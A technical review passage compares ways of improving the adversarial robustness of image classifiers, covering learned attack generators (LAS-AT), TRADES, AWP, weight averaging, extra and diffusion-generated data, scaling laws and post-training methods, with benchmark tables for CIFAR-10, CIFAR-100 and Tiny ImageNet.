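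The strategy network raised the robust accuracy of TRADES by 0.75 points on CIFAR-10 and lowered its clean accuracy by 0.48. This could be another point on the same trade-off curve. On the other two datasets, it raised both accuracies by about two points. But plain TRADES was worse than PGD-AT on those datasets, and adding the strategy network brought its robust accuracy only slightly above that of plain PGD-AT. Its clean accuracy on Tiny ImageNet was still lower.

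In the LAS-AT experiments, adding TRADES to training that already uses the strategy network helps little, although the learned generator does improve TRADES somewhat. On CIFAR-10, switching from LAS-AT to LAS-TRADES raises robust accuracy by 0.57 points and lowers clean accuracy by 0.99 points. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, the switch lowers both robust and clean accuracy.

AWP was a better partner. Adding the strategy network to it gave these results, again with AutoAttack:

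| Dataset | AWP | LAS-AWP |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.57 / 53.90 | 87.74 / 55.52 |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.38 / 28.86 | 64.89 / 30.77 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 41.48 / 17.34 | 45.26 / 18.42 |

LAS-AWP has higher clean and robust accuracy than LAS-TRADES on all three datasets. Jia and colleagues' published training commands include an option for β in LAS-TRADES but not in LAS-AWP, which suggests that LAS-AWP uses the PGD-AT loss. The benefit of LAS is smaller for a very large network. With a WRN-70-16 on CIFAR-10, LAS-AWP reached 85.66% clean and 57.61% robust accuracy, compared with 85.29% and 57.20% for a network of the same size by Gowal and colleagues.

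### What else LAS-TRADES changes

Jia and colleagues say that LAS-TRADES keeps the training loss of TRADES. Their general formulas use the cross-entropy, and they do not specify whether PGD in LAS-TRADES maximizes the cross-entropy or the KL divergence. This choice could matter as much as the strategy network. Gowal and colleagues gained 0.85 points of robust accuracy without extra images by using the cross-entropy, while LAS-TRADES gained 0.75 points on CIFAR-10.

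β probably varies too. The paper gives one set of ranges for the strategy network, with radii from 3/255 to 15/255, but the published commands are more specific:

| Setting | LAS-AT, CIFAR-10 | LAS-TRADES, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Radius | 3/255 to 15/255 | 5/255 to 9/255 |
| Step size | 1/255 to 5/255 | 2/255 to 4/255 |
| Number of steps | 3 to 14 | 7 to 14 |
| β | not used | 5 to 9 |

If the strategy network also sets β, and its score includes the whole TRADES loss, it can raise the score by increasing β without finding a more harmful perturbation. That would explain why LAS-TRADES gained robust accuracy and lost clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, but not why its clean accuracy rose by two points on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. Smaller radii might explain that rise, since the allowed values for those datasets range from 5/255 to 10/255.

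The radius also confounds the LAS-AT results. Gowal and colleagues gained about one point of robust accuracy with PGD-AT by training at 9.6/255 instead of 8/255, and LAS-AT's strategy network can choose much larger radii. But their clean accuracy fell by 1.25 points, while LAS-AT raised it by 1.06 on CIFAR-10, so a large fixed radius is not the whole explanation. Gradually increasing the radius during training might be, and that doesn't require a neural network.

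LAS-AT also takes longer to train. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it needed 365 minutes and PGD-AT needed 261. Training took 1,378 minutes when Jia and colleagues updated the strategy network at the highest frequency they tried, so they chose a much lower one. It still took 333 minutes at the lowest frequency, so these updates don't explain most of the 104-minute difference from PGD-AT. Most of it may come from running the strategy network on every image and from attacks with more than ten steps. The comparison therefore gives LAS-AT more training time, although giving PGD more steps would probably not be enough for PGD-AT to match LAS-AT's results.

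Their main results give one figure per network, with no spread between runs. If the WRN-34-10s vary as much as Gowal and colleagues' repeated PGD-AT runs did, the difference between two networks has a standard deviation of about 0.33 points. The 0.75-point gain of LAS-TRADES over TRADES is then probably real, but its 0.57-point lead over LAS-AT could be chance. The 1.14-point shortfall from the sum of the separate gains depends on four networks, so its standard deviation would be about 0.46 points. The two benefits therefore probably overlap, but the size of the overlap is very uncertain.

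### A control for the varied radius

Jia and colleagues compared LAS-AT with other ways of choosing PGD's settings. Random search and two automatic search methods, using the same ranges, produced less robust networks than LAS-AT under every attack tested. This is evidence that access to a larger radius isn't enough to match LAS-AT. However, a random search usually tries a few fixed settings and keeps the best, so it doesn't reproduce a mixture of radii that changes during training. The comparison also covered only the PGD-AT loss.

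A better control would shuffle the strategy network's outputs across images. In each batch, the network would still produce a radius, step size, number of steps and β for each image, but the training procedure would randomly reassign these combinations among the images before running PGD. The shuffled run would have the same mixture of settings at every stage of training and use almost the same amount of compute, but the settings would no longer be matched to individual images. If robust and clean accuracy stayed the same, the benefit of LAS-TRADES would come from its schedule. A drop in both would mean that the strategy network had learned something about individual images.

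Even a clear drop wouldn't show that the attacks were better in the sense of Zhang, Yu and colleagues, because choosing a radius for each image changes the task as well as the search. Testing that would require another run with the radius fixed at 8/255 and β at 6, in which the strategy network sets only the step size and the number of steps. If this run still beat TRADES under AutoAttack over several seeds, with the same clean accuracy, the improvement would have to come from the search.

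## How do gains from better attacks compare with gains from data, scale and weight averaging?

On CIFAR-10, extra training images have added several times as much robust accuracy as any learned attack generator has added to TRADES. They also raise clean accuracy. Larger networks improve both kinds of accuracy too. Weight averaging and AWP, which change how training handles the network's weights and add little computation, produce gains that roughly match or exceed those from the generators.

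Most of the figures below come from Gowal and colleagues, who changed one part of a WRN-28-10's training at a time. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (Wu, Xia and Wang, 2020) measured AWP on a WRN-34-10. The generator row gives the range for the WideResNets in the previous section. All changes are in percentage points.

| Change | Starting point | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
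|---|---|---|---|
| 16 PGD steps instead of 10 | PGD-AT | +1.05 | +0.51 |
| Learned attack generator | TRADES | −1.68 to +0.89 | +0.75 to +1.95 |
| Weight averaging | PGD-AT | −0.23 | +1.41 |
| AWP | PGD-AT | −0.50 | +1.44 |
| AWP | TRADES | +0.71 | +3.09 |
| WRN-46-20 instead of WRN-28-10 | PGD-AT | +2.37 | +2.44 |
| 500,000 extra images | PGD-AT | +6.08 | +7.61 |

The starting points and test attacks differ slightly, so small differences between rows are not meaningful. These mismatches are far too small to explain the gap between the last row and the others.

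### Weight averaging

Weight averaging keeps a second copy of the weights, $\theta'$, which follows the trained weights $\theta$ slowly:

$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\theta' + (1-\tau)\theta.$$

Training continues with $\theta$, and only the final network uses $\theta'$. With $\tau = 0.999$, $\theta'$ is roughly an average over the last 1,000 steps, or two and a half epochs of CIFAR-10 in Gowal and colleagues' setup. Averaging needs no extra forward or backward passes.

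Without extra images, the three largest values of $\tau$ they tried raised robust accuracy by 1.30 to 1.51 points, so the 1.41-point gain they quote doesn't depend on choosing one particular value. Clean accuracy changed by less than half a point. The averaged network also stayed near its peak robustness for about 25 epochs, so the exact stopping time matters less.

With 500,000 extra images, the best setting raised robust accuracy by only 0.73 points, and $\tau = 0.999$ lowered it by 1.25 points. Those runs took a quarter as many steps, so the average probably included weights from too early in training.

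### Adversarial weight perturbation

AWP trains the network to keep a low loss even when someone changes its weights slightly for the worse. Suppose two sets of weights both have an adversarial loss of 1.0, but the worst small change raises it to 1.1 for one and to 1.5 for the other. PGD-AT has no preference between them, while AWP prefers the first. Wu, Xia and Wang had noticed that the loss became more sensitive to such changes as robust overfitting set in. If $\rho(w)$ is the adversarial loss on the training images, their objective is

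$$\min_w \max_v \; \rho(w+v), \qquad \|v_l\| \le \gamma\|w_l\| \text{ for every layer } l.$$

The limit is relative because layers differ in scale. In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves the predictions unchanged, so a fixed limit would mean little. One training step has four parts:

1. An ordinary ten-step attack produces the perturbed images.
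2. One gradient step on the weights raises the loss for the whole batch, changing each layer by at most 0.5% of its length.
3. The procedure computes the gradient of the loss at these worse weights.
4. It restores the original weights and uses that gradient to update them.

For TRADES, the loss in the second and third parts is the TRADES loss. AWP adds about 8% to training time.

Adversarial weight perturbation raised TRADES's clean accuracy from 84.65% to 85.36% and its robust accuracy from 53.08% to 56.17%. The 53.08% baseline may come from an older network, as in the A2 comparison, but Wu, Xia and Wang also found a gain of 2.94 points under PGD-20, so a gain of about three points is plausible.

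Xu and colleagues' baselines for TRADES, MART and AWP exactly match this paper's figures, so A2 and AWP are easy to compare. Adding AWP to TRADES gave 1.14 points more robustness than adding A2, and 0.18 points less accuracy on clean images.

*Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) attributes AWP's gain mainly to less robust overfitting, and also reports that large weight perturbations lower robustness. Wu, Xia and Wang's results for a PreActResNet-18 partly support the first claim. AWP raised the PGD-20 accuracy of PGD-AT's last checkpoint from 44.44% to 54.73%, but that of its best checkpoint only from 52.79% to 55.39%. Early stopping would therefore capture much, but not all, of the benefit. Gowal and colleagues suspect that weight averaging has a similar effect, in which case the gains from AWP and weight averaging wouldn't simply add up.

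### Larger networks and unlabelled images

The WRN-46-20 still outperformed the WRN-28-10 when both were trained using PGD-AT with the 500,000 extra images. Its clean accuracy was 1.15 points higher, at 92.08%, and its robust accuracy was 2.73 points higher, at 61.14%. Depth seems to be a better use of computation than width. A WRN-46-15 takes about as long to train as a WRN-28-20, but was 0.96 points more robust without the extra images and 0.66 points more robust with them.

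Carmon and colleagues (2019) selected 500,000 extra images from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from the web, for robust self-training with TRADES. Their WRN-28-10 reached 89.69% clean and 59.53% robust accuracy.

Gowal and colleagues repeated the selection with their own classifier. They removed duplicates of the test images, scored the rest and kept the highest-scoring pictures for each class:

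| Extra images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 90.95% | 57.29% |
| 500,000 | 90.68% | 59.12% |
| 1,000,000 | 91.00% | 58.89% |

The second half million images didn't help, probably because lower-scoring images are less likely to show any of the ten classes. With the million images, raising the share of extra images in each batch from 50% to 70% added 1.32 points of robust accuracy. Changing the classifier that picks the images made a difference of 0.71 points with 500,000 images, about as much as LAS-AT's generator added to TRADES on CIFAR-10.

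### Generated images

Diffusion models learn to turn random noise into new images that resemble a dataset, so they can overcome the shortage of suitable pictures by supplying tens or hundreds of millions of training images. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Zekai Wang and colleagues, 2023) used them to set a robustness record.

The next table compares their networks with Gowal and colleagues' best ones. All are WRN-70-16s, and each cell gives clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack, in per cent:

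| Dataset and threat | No extra images | Web images | Diffusion images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 85.29 / 57.20 | 91.10 / 65.88 | 93.26 / 70.69 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 90.90 / 74.50 | 94.74 / 80.53 | 95.54 / 84.97 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 60.86 / 30.03 | 69.15 / 36.88 | 75.22 / 42.67 |

Gowal and colleagues combined TRADES with weight averaging and SiLU, a smoother activation function. The diffusion recipe uses the same parts but differs in details such as label smoothing, which trains the network towards slightly less than full confidence. The main difference between the columns is the data. Compared with training without extra images, adding generated images raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 14 points and robust accuracy by almost 13, which a higher β in TRADES could not do.

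### Scaling laws for adversarial training

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how far this approach can go. They trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated images from several diffusion models. They measured image quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is 0 if they match. One of the relations they fitted is equivalent to

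$$L = \frac{A}{N^{p}} + \frac{B\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{r}}{D^{q}} + E\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{s},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training images and $L$ the TRADES loss on attacked test images at β = 5. The other letters are constants estimated from the training runs. A larger network shrinks the first term and more images shrink the second. Only better images shrink the third, which is the loss that remains with unlimited computation. It is 0.56 for images with an FID of 1.76 and 0.48 for perfect ones. The relation also predicted the losses of networks trained on two sets of images that hadn't been part of the fit.

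For good images, the relation implies that network size and the number of images should grow at nearly the same rate. With 100 times as much computation, the best choice is a network about 9 times larger and about 11 times as many images. By this standard, the earlier record-holder, a WRN-70-16 with 267 million parameters, had too many parameters for its data. With the same training budget, a WRN-82-8 with 79 million parameters reached 93.11% clean accuracy and 71.59% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, beating the WRN-70-16's robust accuracy by 0.9 points.

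Their best network, a WRN-94-16 trained on 500 million samples, reached 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. Another network, trained entirely on generated images, reached 93.27% and 71.7%.

Scaling alone is unlikely to raise robust accuracy much further. The relation predicts that it levels off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect images. Reaching roughly human performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 modern GPUs. That figure is extrapolated from far smaller training runs, the best of which took a little over $10^{21}$ operations. The prediction also assumes WideResNets, TRADES and a ten-step PGD attack. A better architecture, loss or attack could change the fitted constants, so the prediction doesn't limit what a new training method could achieve.

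### How people did on the same images

AutoAttack made the WRN-94-16 misclassify 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team correctly classified about 64% of the attacked versions of these images on average. If they would also have recognised every image the network got right, their accuracy on the full test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the attacked images invalid because they no longer clearly showed the labelled class. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network. Attacks on a very robust network can apparently turn a picture of one thing into a fairly convincing picture of another, even at 8/255. Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49% and the estimate for humans to 96.46%.

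The agreement between 90.46% and the scaling law could be partly coincidence. Three researchers are a tiny sample, they also misread some clean images, and the attack was designed to fool the network, not people. But the invalid images are direct evidence that 100% would be the wrong target, and they weaken the assumption that the correct label always stays the same within the usual radius.

### Changes made after training

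Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, raised the AutoAttack score of the WRN-94-16 without retraining it. Their method adds an operation before each activation function. For each channel of the network, it measures the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the values on the training set, then applies

$$a \mapsto \begin{cases} \mu & \text{if } |a-\mu| \le \alpha\sigma \\ a & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

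If the mean is 0.2, the standard deviation is 1 and $\alpha$ is 0.25, every value from −0.05 to 0.45 becomes 0.2. The idea is that small variations around the mean contain little useful information but give an attacker room to work. These are the results under AutoAttack:

| Dataset and network | Before: clean / robust | After: clean / robust |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-94-16 | 93.68 / 73.71 | 93.63 / 75.28 |
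| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 | 75.22 / 42.67 | 75.17 / 44.78 |
| ImageNet, Swin-L | 78.92 / 59.56 | 78.86 / 62.12 |

The gain of 1.57 points on CIFAR-10 is probably not real robustness, although it looks better than the gains from most generators and comes with almost no loss of clean accuracy. The operation has a gradient of zero wherever it replaces a value with the mean, and Amini and colleagues acknowledge that it masks gradients. They report that the gain holds under black-box attacks and mostly holds under an attack adapted to the method. However, RobustBench lists the CIFAR-10 network at 73.10% under an adapted attack, which is below the network's AutoAttack accuracy without the operation.

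MixedNUTS also leaves training unchanged, but combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one at test time. Bunzel lists its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 as about 95.2%, which is 4.27 points below the best ordinary network and the smallest gap for any robust model.

An example shows why this can work. Suppose the final prediction is a weighted average of the two networks' class probabilities, with a weight of 0.7 on the robust network. On a clean image, the robust network gives the correct class 0.4 and a wrong class 0.5, while the ordinary network gives the correct class 0.99. The average for the correct class is 0.58, so the combined prediction is right even though the robust network's is wrong. Under attack, the ordinary network gives a wrong class 0.99. If the robust network gives the correct class 0.7 and that wrong class 0.2, the correct class still has the higher average, 0.49 to 0.44.

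If the robust network gave them 0.5 and 0.3 instead, the wrong class would win. A mixture therefore loses some robustness on images where the robust network is right but unsure. It works best when the robust network is more confident in its correct predictions under attack than in its mistakes on clean images. It also needs both networks to classify each image.

### Pretrained transformers

Wang, Ding and Wang started with ImageNet-pretrained transformers and fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10. In ViT-B, which has about 86 million parameters, 5% of the parameters accounted for 67.7% of the total size of the adversarial gradients. Setting those parameters to zero in the finished network lowered its PGD-20 accuracy from 43.60% to 3.70%, while zeroing a random 5% lowered it only to 39.48%.

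The SAFT method therefore updates only the parameters with the largest gradients. On ViT-B, it changed 3.6% of the parameters and was more robust than full fine-tuning under all four attacks tested. It also beat LoRA, a common method that trains small added matrices, by 3.04 points in clean accuracy and 2.83 points in accuracy under PGD-20.

SAFT saves memory, but the fully fine-tuned ViT-B is far less robust than the best convolutional networks. It had 85.04% clean accuracy and 43.60% accuracy under PGD-20, whereas the slightly smaller WRN-82-8 had 93.11% and 71.59% under the stronger AutoAttack. The architectures and training lengths also differ, but pretraining on ordinary ImageNet pictures didn't replace adversarial training on huge numbers of CIFAR-like images. SAFT can use PGD-AT, TRADES or MART as its loss, so it isn't an alternative to TRADES or a better attack.

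### Would a generator help the leading recipe?

The leading CIFAR-10 recipe already uses TRADES, but with an ordinary attack. Bartoldson and colleagues followed Zekai Wang and colleagues in using β = 5, ten PGD steps of 2/255, weight averaging and generated images. MeanSparse modifies the network after training. Peng and colleagues (2023) also used a ten-step attack to train RaWideResNet-70-16, a modified architecture that reached 71.07%. None of these recipes uses a learned generator to produce attacks. The newest model in Bunzel's July 2026 data dates from 2024.

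The closest test of a generator at this scale is the WRN-70-16 that Jia and colleagues trained with LAS-AWP. It gained about 0.4 points on both measures over Gowal and colleagues' network, without extra images in either case. Several other improvements also shrink when there are more data:

| Change | Robust gain without extra images | Robust gain with extra images |
|---|---|---|
| 16 PGD steps instead of 10, PGD-AT | +0.51 | +0.46 |
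| Cross-entropy attack in TRADES | +0.85 | −0.47 |
| TRADES trained at 8.8/255 | +0.89 | −0.24 |
| Weight averaging, PGD-AT | +1.41 | +0.73 |
| AWP in TRADES | +3.09 | +0.52 |

The third row also suggests that a larger TRADES radius could replace a generator with less compute. Without extra images, raising the radius by a tenth improved robustness as much as LAS-AT's strategy network did, and clean accuracy rose by 0.19 points. With extra images, the same change lowered clean accuracy by 1.50 points. Most of these figures come from single runs, and the AWP comparison also changes the network. Still, if a generator mainly prevents overfitting, it would probably add less when training rarely repeats an image.

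The leading results show that a network can reach almost 74% robust accuracy without a learned generator, but not whether adding one would help. Bartoldson and colleagues varied the network size and the data but kept the attack fixed, because each large run is expensive. Their recipe also omits AWP, which is better supported by evidence than any of the generators.

A WRN-82-8 would be large enough for a useful test and would need much less computation than the WRN-94-16. Plain TRADES should get the same total computation in the comparison, since a generator adds to training time. A generator would be worth using only if it helped more than spending that time on a larger network or more generated images.
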